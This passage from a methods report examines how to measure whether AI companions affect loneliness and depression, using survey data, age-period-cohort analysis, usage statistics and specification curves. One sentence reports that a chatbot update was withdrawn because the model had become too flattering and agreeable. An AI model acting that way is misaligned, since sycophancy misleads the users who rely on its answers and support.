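The explanations can be compared by what each would lead us to expect in four kinds of data.

| Explanation | Self-reports | Diagnoses | Emergency visits | Suicides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More depression | Rise | Rise | Self-harm rises | Probably rise |
| Greater openness | Rise | Rise | Rise if more people seek help | Little change, unless recording changes |
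| Prevalence inflation | Rise | Rise | Some rise if labelling makes people worse | Little change, or a small rise |
| Screening guidance of 2011 | Little change | Rise from 2012, mostly in US girls | Ideation rises | No rise |
| Coding instruction of 2016 | No change | Secondary ideation codes jump | Ideation jumps, self-harm stays level | No change |
| **US data** | Up from about 2012, down since 2021 | Up | Ideation up in New Jersey; self-harm up nationally but level in New Jersey | Up from 2007–09, down since 2018 |

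The coding instruction explains the jump in suicidal ideation in New Jersey very well, but almost nothing else. The screening guidance could explain some of the extra diagnoses among American girls, but not the suicides or the rise in self-harm in other countries.

Greater openness about depression is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because it could raise self-reports, diagnoses and visits together. But it doesn't easily explain the rise in suicides or the recent improvement. If openness were the whole explanation, teenagers would have to have become much less open between 2021 and 2025. It seems more likely that they felt better as the pandemic receded. A real fall after 2021 wouldn't prove that the earlier rise was real, but it would show that these surveys can detect more than a steady growth in openness.

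Distress among American teenagers, particularly girls, probably did increase during the 2010s, but the size of the increase is much less certain. Some of the rise in self-reports may come from teenagers being more open about their distress or having a broader idea of what counts as depression, and nobody has measured how much. Outside the United States, the evidence varies too much between countries to support a single conclusion.

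### Pairing self-reports with other outcomes

A study of AI companions should pair every self-report with an outcome that changes in reporting habits can't easily affect. Suppose average reported loneliness rises by 0.06 SD in two years. If the time people spend with friends also falls from ten hours a week to eight, a greater willingness to admit to loneliness probably doesn't explain the whole rise. If they still spend ten hours with friends, a change in reporting becomes more plausible, although people can also become lonelier without seeing their friends less.

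Time spent with other people is probably the best measure to pair with a loneliness scale. Researchers can collect it with a diary in which people go through the previous day hour by hour and say who was with them. This is still a self-report, but "I ate dinner with my brother" leaves less room for interpretation than "I feel isolated". The diary needs to record conversations with chatbots separately, so that nobody counts them as time with other people.

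Informants, such as parents, teachers or flatmates, can describe changes that the person has not noticed or doesn't want to mention. But a parent who has just seen a news report about chatbots and suicide may start to see their child as withdrawn. It is therefore better to ask parents how many days the child stayed in their room after school than whether the child seems depressed. Teachers who do not know which pupils use companions would be especially useful.

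Health records are most useful for severe and specific events, such as an injury from self-harm that needed treatment. Researchers should choose the codes in advance, report suicidal ideation separately from self-harm, and list every change in guidance or payment rules during the study. They can also have reviewers who don't know the dates read a random sample of clinical notes from each year, using the same definitions throughout. If the number of coded cases rises by 50% and the reviewers find no increase, the rise is probably due to a change in coding.

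Publicity about chatbots could change what doctors record. Suppose 1,000 teenagers a year arrive at a group of hospitals with suicidal thoughts, and 30% of them use companions. If staff ask one in ten patients about chatbots, they will record about 30 companion users. After a widely reported lawsuit, they might ask six in ten and record about 180. "Chatbot-related" cases would have grown sixfold even though the patients and their condition were the same. Hospitals could avoid this by asking every patient the same question from the start, or at least by recording whether staff asked.

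News coverage could also affect users' own answers. Someone who has read that companions cause depression may blame the chatbot for an ordinary bad week. Researchers could estimate this effect by showing a random half of the sample a typical news story about chatbot harm before the questionnaire, then comparing the two halves' answers. One story would not have the same effect as a year of headlines, but a clear difference would be a reason not to rely on self-reports alone.

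Companions may also change who sees a doctor. A chatbot that encourages depressed users to get help could raise diagnoses among its users while making them better off. Other users might confide in a chatbot instead of a doctor, so their depression would never appear in the records. Diagnoses among users could therefore rise or fall without a change in how many are ill. Researchers could check for this by giving users and non-users the same clinical interview, whether or not they had sought treatment.

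## Separating the effects of age, period and birth cohort

A rise in loneliness among 15-year-olds could fade as they grow up, stay with them for life, or be part of a rise among people of all ages. Each possibility calls for a different response. If the rise lasts, for example, a health service that sees it in 2030 should expect lonelier 30-year-olds in 2045. To tell the possibilities apart, researchers have to separate age, period and cohort effects. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, report that researchers have attempted this in hundreds, if not thousands, of articles, with little agreement on how.

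### The identification problem

A person's age and the survey year give their approximate birth year, because birth year = survey year − age. Every 15-year-old surveyed in 2025, for example, was born in 2009 or 2010. Researchers therefore cannot vary one of the three while holding the other two fixed.

Suppose average loneliness depends on all three in straight lines, with slopes a for age, p for survey year and c for birth year. Now take any number k, add it to the age and cohort slopes, and subtract it from the period slope:

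new prediction = (a + k) × age + (p − k) × survey year + (c + k) × birth year

new prediction = old prediction + k × (age − survey year + birth year)

new prediction = old prediction + k × 0

The bracket is always zero, so every prediction stays the same and no amount of data can show which slopes are right. Here is an example with average loneliness scores:

| Age | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
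| 15 | 40 (born 2005) | 41 (born 2010) | 42 (born 2015) |
| 20 | 40 (born 2000) | 41 (born 2005) | 42 (born 2010) |
| 25 | 40 (born 1995) | 41 (born 2000) | 42 (born 2005) |

One explanation is that everybody gets 0.2 points lonelier each year, whatever their age or birth year. Setting k to 0.2 gives another, in which the survey year has no effect, but people get 0.2 points lonelier with each year of age, and each birth cohort is 0.2 points lonelier than the one born a year before was at the same age. Both explanations reproduce all nine averages exactly and predict an average of 43 in 2035.

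Fosse and Winship point out that this problem affects only the straight-line part of each effect. Researchers can still locate bends and jumps. If loneliness jumped by three points at every age in 2025 and then stayed level, no combination of straight-line age and cohort effects could reproduce the jump. A jump between birth cohorts would instead appear among 15-year-olds first and among 25-year-olds ten years later.

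### What each design holds constant

A survey in a single year holds the period constant. The difference in scores per year of age is a − c, because people one year older were also born one year earlier. The scores in the 2020 column of the table are the same at every age, which could mean that age and cohort have no effect or that their effects cancel out.

A panel that follows one birth cohort holds birth year constant and measures a + p. The people born in 2005 go from 40 to 42 in the table, either because they grew older or because times changed. A survey that questions a new sample of 15-year-olds every few years holds age constant and measures p + c.

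Combining the designs does not solve the problem, because the third adds no new information about the slopes. Subtracting the first result from the second gives the third: (a + p) − (a − c) = p + c.

### Assumptions that give an answer

The most common way to separate the effects of age, period and birth cohort is to leave one of the three out of the model. A researcher who leaves out birth cohort assumes that it has no linear or nonlinear effect. Researchers can test for nonlinear effects, and Fosse and Winship argue that they always should.

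Others assume that two neighbouring groups are equal, such as ages 5–9 and 10–14 in one analysis of tuberculosis. Even this small assumption fixes the slopes for age, period and cohort. Suppose a researcher assumes that ageing from 20 to 25 has no effect on loneliness, when it adds half a point. Every slope will then be wrong by 0.1 points a year, which adds up to an error of 4 points between people born 40 years apart. Models with different assumptions of this kind fit the data equally well, so a good fit does not show that the assumption was right.

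Some statistical methods make the choice automatically. Hierarchical models, which treat survey years and birth cohorts as random variations around an average, usually estimate a cohort slope close to zero. Fosse and Winship suggest this is because the model has more birth cohorts than survey years or age terms. Another method, the intrinsic estimator, picks the solution with the smallest effects overall, and its estimates can change with the number of survey years.

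Fosse and Winship prefer to set bounds on the effects using plausible assumptions. In the table, a + p = 0.2 and a − c = 0. If earlier research showed that ageing from 15 to 25 does not make people lonelier, a would be zero or negative. Then p would be at least 0.2 and c would be zero or negative, so the period effect would account for at least the whole rise. This method gives a range instead of an exact figure, but readers can see the assumption and decide whether they believe it.

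### The critique of cross-temporal meta-analysis

Critics of cross-temporal meta-analysis, the method behind the claim of rising narcissism, have tested it on artificial data. They generated one sample a year for 25 or 50 years, with 200 or 400 people in each, and made the average rise by a known amount. The method's estimates were about right when the standard deviation among individuals was 1 point, but tended to be too high when it was 0.5 and too low when it was 1.5. The largest overestimate was more than eight times the true change, and the largest underestimate was about a third too low.

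These errors are smaller than they look. In the case of the underestimate, the average rose by 3.75 points and the SD was 1.5 points, so the true change was 2.5 SD. The method gave about 2.4 SD, but the critics counted this as an underestimate because they compared it with 3.75, the change in points. The same mismatch makes the estimates look about twice as large when the SD is 0.5. The eightfold overestimate also involved a tiny change, about 0.025 SD over 25 years, which the method estimated at about 0.10 SD. Chance differences between samples of 200 people can easily produce a gap of that size.

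The older objection is much stronger. A rise among students could be a period effect, because the method measures only p + c, the sum of the period and cohort effects. Twenge's team acknowledged this in 2008 but thought a generational explanation more likely. Twenge has since argued that the distinction may not matter much in practice, because either effect shows that the culture has changed.

That defence is reasonable if the question is only whether students in 2006 differed from students in 1982, but it is not enough for someone deciding how to respond to the change. The critics give the example of an employer who redesigns benefits for young staff when employees of all ages want the same thing.

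### Depression in teenagers and young adults

Keyes and her colleagues used a hierarchical model to analyse answers given between 1991 and 2018 by 1,260,159 US school students aged roughly 13 to 18. Among girls, depressive symptoms fell until 2011 and then rose to a peak in 2018. In the model, the rise was mainly a period effect. The team wrote in Public Health Post that the increases did not differ substantially between birth cohorts. Symptoms rose less among boys than among girls, and more slowly among younger boys.

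Hierarchical models push the cohort slope towards zero, which partly explains why they find no steady cohort trend. But the upturn around 2012 is a change in slope, so it doesn't depend on that assumption. Symptoms started rising at about the same time among girls aged 14, 16 and 18, which points to a period effect. If some lasting harm had begun with girls born in 1998, the rise would have started among 14-year-olds in 2012, 16-year-olds in 2014 and 18-year-olds in 2016.

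Twenge, Cooper and colleagues, in *Age, Period, and Cohort Trends in Mood Disorder and Suicide-Related Outcomes*, applied the same kind of model to the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which had 611,880 participants aged 12 and over. They also found mainly a period effect among 12- to 17-year-olds, but mainly a cohort effect among adults. After adjustment for age and year, 12.8% of people born in 1997 had had a major depressive episode in the past year, compared with 7.3% of those born in 1982.

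A single cause could produce both results. Suppose something made everyone under 26 more depressed from 2011 on and left older people unaffected. Among 12- to 17-year-olds, depression would rise at every age, which would look like a period effect. Among adults, it would rise only in the youngest, who are also the latest-born, so the rise would look like a cohort effect. The raw figures fit this account. Between 2009 and 2017, the rate of depression rose by 63% among 18- to 25-year-olds but did not rise among people aged 26 and over. *Mixed Signals in Child and Adolescent Mental Health and Well‐Being Indicators* looked only at ages 18 to 25 in another survey and found a clear period effect, with smaller and less certain cohort effects.

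Part of the disagreement is about what "cohort effect" means. Twenge and colleagues use the term for any cultural change that affects people differently depending on their age or generation, even if it affects teenagers but wears off by the time they are 30. They could not analyse teenagers and adults together, because the survey asked the two groups different questions about how depression affected their lives. A survey about AI companions should ask people of all ages the same questions.

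To find out whether symptoms last, researchers have to follow the same people over time. In *Depressive Symptoms in Adolescence and Young Adulthood*, Keyes, Kreski and Patrick (2024) followed 36,552 Americans born between 1972 and 2001. Among women born between 1997 and 2001, 19.1% had high depressive symptoms at 18 and 12.1% did at 21 or 22. Among men, the share rose from 13.4% to 15.6%. The 1997–2001 cohort had 1.7 times the odds of high symptoms at 18, and 2.35 times the odds at 21 or 22, compared with people born between 1972 and 1976. Symptoms at 18 predicted later symptoms about as strongly in every cohort, so there was no sign that recent teenagers were outgrowing them faster.

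In the study, the high rates continued into early adulthood, but this doesn't establish that adolescence caused lasting harm. The follow-up ended in 2020, so whatever raised symptoms in the late 2010s may still have been affecting these people at 22. Data on whether they improved after 2021, when teen depression fell, would be more informative. Many participants also dropped out. Among those who finished school in 2015, 69% missed the first follow-up, and the estimate for the newest cohort at 21 or 22 rests on only 643 people. Keyes and colleagues weighted the results to allow for this, but weights based on information from age 18 cannot correct for what happened to people afterwards.

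### What an effect of companions might look like

AI companions reached children and adults within a few years, so a 12-year-old and a 45-year-old may have started using one in the same month. This rapid spread makes the analysis easier, because a sudden change in loneliness would appear as a bend in the earlier trend. If use had grown gradually over 30 years, its effect would be nearly linear and much harder to identify.

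Suppose companion use became common at all ages around 2025 and makes people lonelier. The table shows when each age group would be lonelier than people of the same age were before 2025.

| Type of effect | Aged 15 | Aged 25 | Aged 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period effect at all ages | 2030 and 2040 | 2030 and 2040 | 2030 and 2040 |
| Lasting effect of exposure in adolescence | 2030 and 2040 | 2040 only | Neither year |
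| Temporary effect that ends with adolescence | 2030 and 2040 | Neither year | Neither year |

Comparing people with earlier people of the same age removes ordinary age effects.

The last two rows are identical in 2030. A survey that year could show that teenagers had become lonelier and adults had not, but researchers would have to wait for those teenagers to grow up to see whether the change lasted. A panel that followed 15-year-olds to age 20 would give an earlier indication, but many of them would still be using companions at 20, so any extra loneliness might come from their current use. People who had stopped using them would be more informative, although some might have stopped because they had made friends.

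### Why coincidence in time is weak evidence

Even a clear period effect does not show what caused it. Twenge bases her case against smartphones partly on timing, and her team adds that the smaller period effect among adults came after 2014, which might be consistent with older people adopting smartphones later.

But many other things changed in the early 2010s. Keyes and her colleagues mention the school shooting at Sandy Hook in 2012, after which active-shooter and lockdown drills spread to 95% of US schools by 2015–16. They also list political conflict, parents' debts and drug overdoses. *Screen Use and Suicide in US Youth* found that suicide rates among young men from 1990 to 2017 closely followed poverty and income, though the link was weaker among young women. If symptoms turn upwards only once in a 28-year survey series, a match between that turn and the spread of smartphones is closer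 to one piece of evidence than to 28.

The timing also varies between countries. *Time trends in self-reported depressive symptoms, prescription of antidepressants, sedatives and hypnotics* found that the share of Norwegian girls with symptoms of depression rose most between 2006 and 2012, from 16.7% to 22.3%. That seems early for a cause that took hold around 2012, but the comparison does not show when in those six years the rise came.

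A match in timing is stronger evidence of a cause if groups with more exposure also change more. Twenge's team uses this kind of argument against opioids as an explanation for the rise in depression and distress. Overdoses rose more among people over 25 and were more common among the poor, whereas depression and distress rose mainly among younger people and usually most among those with high family incomes.

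The same test raises a difficulty for the claim that smartphones caused the rise in depression. Between 2010 and 2017, the team's estimated rate of major depressive episodes rose from 9.5% to 15.2% among white teenagers, but only from 8.3% to 8.7% among Black teenagers. Smartphones could explain that difference only if their use grew much less among Black teenagers or affected them much less. *Increases in Depressive Symptoms, Suicide-Related Outcomes, and Suicide Rates Among U.S. Adolescents* found more mental health problems among teenagers with more screen time, but unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time on their phones.

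Researchers could compare regions where companion use grew at different rates. Suppose the share of people using companions rises by 5 percentage points in one region, 15 in a second and 25 in a third, while loneliness rises by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 SD. Loneliness rises by an extra 0.02 SD for each extra 10 points of use, which implies that companions make their users 0.20 SD lonelier, if they don't affect anyone else. A region with no growth in use would still have become 0.01 SD lonelier, so companions would account for about three-quarters of the average rise of 0.04 SD. If loneliness had instead risen by 0.04 SD in all three regions, there would be little reason to blame companions, even if the rise had coincided with their spread.

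This comparison assumes that the regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount. It would be misleading if, for instance, factory closures in the third region had made people both lonelier and more likely to try a companion. Launches and bans provide a stronger test when they happen in different places at different times for reasons unrelated to loneliness.

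## Measuring who uses AI companions and how much

Researchers need to know how many people in each region use AI companions before they can compare regions by use. Published figures for US adults in 2026 range from 4% to 27%, and much of the gap comes from differences in what pollsters asked.

### What to count as exposure

Studies need to measure more than whether someone has ever used an AI companion, because people who answer yes may use them very differently. One might play a pirate on Character.AI for an hour every Saturday, another might spend ten minutes a night telling ChatGPT about her marriage, and a third might have tried Replika once in 2024 and deleted it. There is no reason to expect the same effect on all three.

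Counting companion app users misses people who confide in general assistants, although the type of product is the easiest thing to record. In a Pew Research Center survey of US adults, *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 3% use Character.AI, while 10% use chatbots for emotional support or advice.

The time people spend using AI means little unless we also know what they used it for. In the media census that Common Sense Media published in October 2026, young people who had used AI the day before spent about an hour on it, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute. They could have spent that hour on jokes, role-play or a conversation about self-harm.

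How much people confide in a companion is different from how much time they spend with it. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a Common Sense Media survey of teenagers, found that a third of companion users had discussed something important or serious with a companion instead of a person, though only 4% did so frequently. Ten minutes of such conversation might affect someone more than an hour of role-play.

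An update can also change the exposure overnight. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. Robb and Mann surveyed teenagers in April and May, so two who both used ChatGPT as a companion may have described chatbots that behaved quite differently.

Few users know which version of a chatbot they are talking to, so asking them won't help much. Researchers can instead record the date of every interview, keep a list of release dates, and send each major product the same test messages every month. If a chatbot suggested ringing a friend in 40 of 100 replies to messages expressing loneliness in March but only 10 of 100 in April, an hour of use in April was a different exposure from an hour in March.

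### Adults

The best recent national survey of US adults is from Pew, which questioned 5,119 people between 17 and 23 February 2026. Pew first asked, "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?" and 49% said yes. It then asked those users about particular purposes. Of all adults, 10% used chatbots "for emotional support or advice" and 4% "for companionship". Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

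Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) gives a much higher figure: 27% of adult internet users in the United States have significant emotional or social interactions with AI. These include confiding in a chatbot, asking for advice on important life issues and rehearsing a romantic conversation. Someone could do all of these and still tell Pew that they don't use chatbots for companionship. About a third of the 27%, or 9% of adult internet users, regard the AI as a friend, which is much closer to Pew's figures.

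Even estimates of general use disagree. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), another Elon University survey, conducted in May, found that 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week. Three months earlier, Pew had found that 49% ever use a chatbot. Adoption is unlikely to have grown that fast, so the gap probably reflects differences in wording or sampling.

In August 2024, Pew asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, and 33% said they had. In 2026 it asked whether they "ever use" one, which should exclude people who tried a chatbot once and stopped. The rise of 16 percentage points between the two surveys may therefore understate the real growth.

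### Children and young adults

The most quoted figure on AI companions is Robb and Mann's finding that 72% of US teenagers have used one. They surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17, after showing them a definition of companions. The definition covered "digital friends or characters" such as Character.AI and Replika, as well as ChatGPT or Claude when used as a companion, but excluded homework helpers.

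Some teenagers may have ignored the definition. *One-Third of Teens Are as 'Satisfied' Talking to a Chatbot* (Klein, 2025) reports that Robb himself wondered whether they had confused companions with ordinary chatbots. The answers give this slight support, since only 33% of all teenagers reported any social use, such as role-play, friendship or practising conversation. Mistaken yes answers would also distort a comparison with non-users. If half of the self-declared users had only asked ChatGPT about homework, the measured gap in loneliness could be about half its true size.

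Surveys agree more closely on use for a specific purpose than on their headline figures. In Robb and Mann's survey, 12% of teenagers used companions for emotional or mental health support. Pew also found 12% when it asked teenagers about using chatbots for emotional support or advice (Silberling, 2026, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*). Pew surveyed 1,458 teenagers in September and October 2025 (Engadget, *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*).

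Broader wording produces higher figures. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 people aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed "feelings or personal problems" with it. That is about 32% of the whole sample, but only about 11% of the sample did so at least weekly. Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) describes a Gallup study of more than 16,000 young people outside the United States, in which 33% said they had an AI companion. Having a companion suggests a lasting relationship, whereas having used one could mean a single conversation.

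The October census found that 65% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used AI in their free time. The share rose with age from 36% at 9 to 73% at 13. Weekly use was 26% among 9- to 12-year-olds and 47% among teenagers. These figures combine chatbots and companions, so they only set an upper limit on free-time companion use.

In the March survey, 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot, compared with nearly half in the October census. The October figure leaves out schoolwork, so the difference doesn't show that children were giving up chatbots. The Jed Foundation's survey of 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17 found that 90% had used a chatbot, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Nearly two-thirds used one both for schoolwork and either as a companion or when distressed. Because that figure combines companionship with distress, it doesn't measure how common companionship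 is.

Mental health advice is a narrower category. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026, JAMA Pediatrics) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. It asked whether they had ever sought mental health advice from a chatbot, specifically when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Overall, 19.2% said yes, as did 24.1% of those aged 18 to 21.

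The team describes this as an increase of almost half in a year, from 13.1%. The earlier figure comes from *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025), which used data from February and March 2025, so the gap between the surveys was about nine months. The first survey's questions also referred to "generative AI" instead of chatbots and did not mention stress, and its sample came from two survey panels instead of one. Including "stressed" in the question could add anyone who had asked ChatGPT for help with exam nerves to the count.

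Regular use does not seem to have risen. In the first survey, 65.5% of those who had sought advice did so at least monthly, or 8.6% of all respondents. In the second, 42.8% did, or 8.2% of all respondents. With samples of about a thousand, a modest rise or fall is still possible. But the apparent growth was among people who seek this advice less than once a month, so a study of regular users would have found hardly any.

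| Sample | What the question covered | Share saying yes |
|---|---|---|
| 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Ever use a chatbot | 49% |
| Same adults | Ever use one for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Same adults | Ever use one for companionship | 4% |
| US adult internet users, published September 2026 | Significant emotional or social interactions with AI | 27% |
| 1,060 US teenagers aged 13–17, April–May 2025 | Have used an AI companion | 72% |
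| Same teenagers | Use one for emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| 1,009 people aged 12–21, November 2025 | Have asked a chatbot for mental health advice | 19% |
| 1,204 people aged 9–17, March 2026 | Have discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 32% |
| 1,211 people aged 9–17, published October 2026 | Have used AI in free time | 65% |

Researchers estimating a population effect from one of these rates should choose the rate that defines users the same way as their estimate of the effect on users. To measure how much the wording matters, a pollster could randomly split one sample into thirds and ask the first about "chatbots", the second about "companions" and the third about "chatbots for emotional support".

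### Reported time and logged time

Social media researchers relied for years on people's own estimates of how long they spent online. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (Douglas Parry and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies that compared such estimates with logs, and the average correlation was only 0.38. Scores on questionnaires about "problematic" use correlated even more weakly with logged use, at 0.25. Participants overestimated their use in some samples and underestimated it in others, so researchers can't correct the estimates by scaling them all down.

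Random errors in reported use make its association with loneliness look weaker than it is:

observed correlation = true correlation × correlation between reported and actual use

Suppose the true correlation between companion use and loneliness is 0.20, and people report companion use as badly as they report other media use. The observed correlation would be

0.20 × 0.38 = 0.076.

A study would need about 200 people to detect a correlation of 0.20 with 80% power, but nearly 1,360 to detect one of 0.076. An estimate of the extra loneliness per hour of use would shrink even more, to about 14% (0.38²) of its true size. Random error may also have hidden part of the disputed association with social media use, because the large surveys that Orben and Przybylski analysed used self-reports.

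Errors in reported use that are related to mood can create a false link between loneliness and use. Suppose lonely users and other users both spend five hours a week with a companion. The lonely users, who feel worse about it, report six hours, and the others report four. The survey would show lonely users spending 50% more time with companions, although there is no difference.

Lonely users might also hide their use, which would bias the result in the other direction. In the JAMA Pediatrics survey, 63.3% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. Some users may not want to report it in a survey either, particularly if they answer at home with a parent nearby.

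Researchers can find out which error they have by logging use in part of the sample. With logs for 500 of 5,000 participants, they could compare reported and actual hours for lonely users and for everyone else, then use the differences to correct the other participants' answers. Asking about yesterday instead of a typical day should also help, because people have less to remember.

### Logs, donated chats and company data

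Each source of data on companion use has different gaps.

| Source | Accuracy | Privacy | Who or what is missing | Independence from the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Poor for minutes, better for purpose | Least intrusive | People who refuse surveys or hide their use | Full |
| Device logs | Good for minutes in an app, no information on purpose | Reveal daily habits | Other devices, and people who refuse tracking | High |
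| Donated chat histories | Exact words and times | Very intrusive, also for friends mentioned in chats | Deleted chats, and people with the most to hide | Moderate, since the company decides what users can export |
| Company data | Near-complete for one product, including model versions | Users may not know that researchers are studying them | Non-users and use of rival products | Low, unless outsiders control the analysis |

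Device logs can correct bad estimates of time, but a tracker on a child's phone would miss a lot of AI use on other devices. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 44% of young AI users used AI on a school computer or tablet, and 26% used it on a shared family device. Logs also don't show whether an hour on ChatGPT was spent on homework or on talking about a break-up.

Researchers can ask participants to export their conversations and donate them, ideally after software on the participant's own computer has removed names or reduced the text to counts of topics. Few people agree to do this. In the Character.AI study *The Rise of AI Companions*, 1,131 users completed the survey but only 244 donated chats. If the people who confide most are the least willing to donate, the donated chats will make companion use look more casual than it is.

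Company data avoid this because the company already has every user's conversations. But companies usually count messages or accounts rather than people. If everyone sends the same number of messages, and 10% of users seek emotional support in a fifth of theirs, only 2% of all messages will be about emotional support. A company could publish that figure, and readers might conclude that hardly anyone uses the product this way. Companies' records of users' ages are also unreliable. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, yet more than a third of 9-year-olds have used one, presumably often with a false birth date or someone else's account.

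A large study could ask everyone why they use AI companions, measure time spent using logs from a random subsample, and study what people confide using chats donated by a smaller group. It would need the company mainly to say when it updated the model and what changed.

### Questions for national health surveys

Health surveys have little room for new questions, so the first two items below are the ones to add now. The first is the question about company suggested earlier, and the second covers the same two weeks.

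- In the past two weeks, how often did you talk to an AI chatbot because you wanted company?
- In the past two weeks, how often did you use an AI chatbot for emotional support or personal advice?
- Yesterday, about how many minutes did you spend using AI chatbots for either of these purposes?
- Which chatbot do you use most for these purposes?
- Have you ever told an AI chatbot something important that you have not told any person?

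Everyone should get the first two questions, because an opening question about chatbots in general would filter out people who talk to a character in a game and don't think of it as a chatbot. The questions should leave out the word "companion", since teenagers seem to interpret it so broadly. Product names will go out of date, so researchers should expect to change the examples and to test the old and new lists side by side each time.

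Charities and research institutes run most of the surveys that have added questions like these. Common Sense Media's March survey comes closest to what is needed. It measures how often young people use AI for each purpose, includes questions about loneliness and happiness, and is the first in a planned series. Common Sense Media's October census measured AI use for the first time but grouped chatbots and companions together. The Jed Foundation asked pupils about suicidal thoughts and attempts as well as AI use.

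Most of these samples are too small to show a population effect, and all of them are too recent. It would be more useful to add the first two items to long-running government surveys, such as the National Survey on Drug Use and Health and the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, than to run another stand-alone poll of a thousand teenagers.

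## Comparing users with non-users: how analysis choices change the answer

The cheapest way to look for an effect of companions is to survey people once about their use and well-being, then compare those who use companions more with those who use them less. The result can depend on choices the researcher makes after collecting the data.

### Opposite headlines from one survey

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, a revised version of *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. The well-being score was the average of their answers to six questions, on life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. Seven more questions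 measured how intensely people used chatbots, including how long they chatted each day and how much chatting had become part of their routine.

People who used chatbots more intensely reported higher well-being, by 0.27 for each standard deviation of intensity. But the 11.8% who used them mainly for companionship scored 0.48 lower than people with other motives and the same intensity. Both figures come from the same regression, so a journalist could accurately report that heavy chatbot users are happier or that people who turn to chatbots for company are unhappier. The coefficients are labelled standardised, but the well-being score seems to be in its original units, so 0.48 probably doesn't mean about half a standard deviation.

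The team also found that the gap in well-being between companionship users and others was wider among intense users. The gap widened because more intense users with other motives reported higher well-being (0.30 per SD), while well-being hardly changed with intensity among people who mainly wanted companionship (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01 per SD). However, companionship users who were more willing to confide in chatbots reported lower well-being (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30 per SD). Neither pattern was statistically significant when the team instead identified companionship users from people's own descriptions of their chatbots, a definition that covered 51% of the sample.

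A single coefficient can be interpreted in two ways. Intense use and a large circle of friends and relatives each went with higher well-being, but their combined association was smaller than the sum of the two (an interaction of −0.11). Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of friendship. The same coefficient also means that intense use went with a larger gain in well-being among people with a small circle (0.25 + 0.11 = 0.36 per SD) than among people with a large one (0.25 − 0.11 = 0.14). These results contradict Stanford HAI's report that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small networks.

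The survey included only established users, so it can't show how they differ from people who have never tried a companion or who gave up within a month. It also measured everything at one time.

### Confounding and reverse causation

Lonely people may seek out AI companions, which would make users lonelier than non-users even if companions had no effect. Suppose 20% of a population have few friends and an average loneliness score of 50, while everyone else averages 40. Half of the people with few friends use companions, compared with 10% of the rest, and within each group users are as lonely as non-users. Users would average 45.6 overall and non-users 41.2. The number of friends is a confounder because it affects both companion use and loneliness.

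Confounding can even hide a benefit. If companions reduced every user's loneliness by 3 points, users would average 42.6 and still be lonelier than non-users. Comparing users and non-users with similar numbers of friends would reveal the benefit in this example, because friendship is the only confounder. In a real survey, users might also differ from non-users in shyness, health, working hours or many other things that nobody measured.

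Reverse causation is a separate problem, in which the outcome affects the exposure. A man who started chatting with an AI companion last month because his marriage had ended may give the same survey answers as one whose chatting drove his wife away. Adjusting for age, income and personality would not distinguish the two cases. A researcher would need to know which came first, and even a panel survey that records the order leaves some doubt about the cause.

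Zhang and colleagues mention both problems and say that their design cannot establish causality. But Diyi Yang, who led the research, made a stronger claim in the publicity, telling Stanford HAI that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". That may be true, but the survey measured loneliness only once, so it cannot show that anyone became lonelier.

### Running every defensible analysis

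Researchers who can choose between many analyses may, without meaning to, pick one that supports what they already believe. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, proposed listing every reasonable choice of outcome, exposure, control variables and subgroup, then running every combination. For the Character.AI survey, the list might include three measures of companionship, seven outcomes (the six questions and their average), analyses with and without network size, analyses with and without intensity, and results for everyone, for men and for women. That makes 3 × 7 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 252 analyses, or specifications.

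The researcher plots the results in order, from the most negative to the most positive, above a grid that marks the choices behind each one. Readers can then see whether, say, all the negative results come from one question. To test whether the whole set could have arisen by chance, the researcher then creates artificial datasets with no association, runs every analysis on each, and checks how often the median result is at least as far from zero as the real median.

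Orben and Przybylski applied the method in 2019 to three surveys with 355,358 participants, mostly aged 12 to 18. Two were American, the Youth Risk Behavior Survey and Monitoring the Future. The third was the Millennium Cohort Study, which follows British children born around 2000. *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of Orben's doctoral thesis, explains that they let almost any combination of the well-being questions serve as the outcome. This gave 372 specifications for the first survey, 40,966 for the second and about 604 million for the third, of which they ran 20,004.

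The median associations were −0.035, −0.005 and −0.032. These are standardised coefficients (β), so in the first survey, teenagers whose technology use was one standard deviation (SD) higher typically scored 0.035 SD lower on well-being. The associations were very unlikely to be due to chance, but technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. The University of Oxford used this figure in its headline, *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing, new study finds* (2019).

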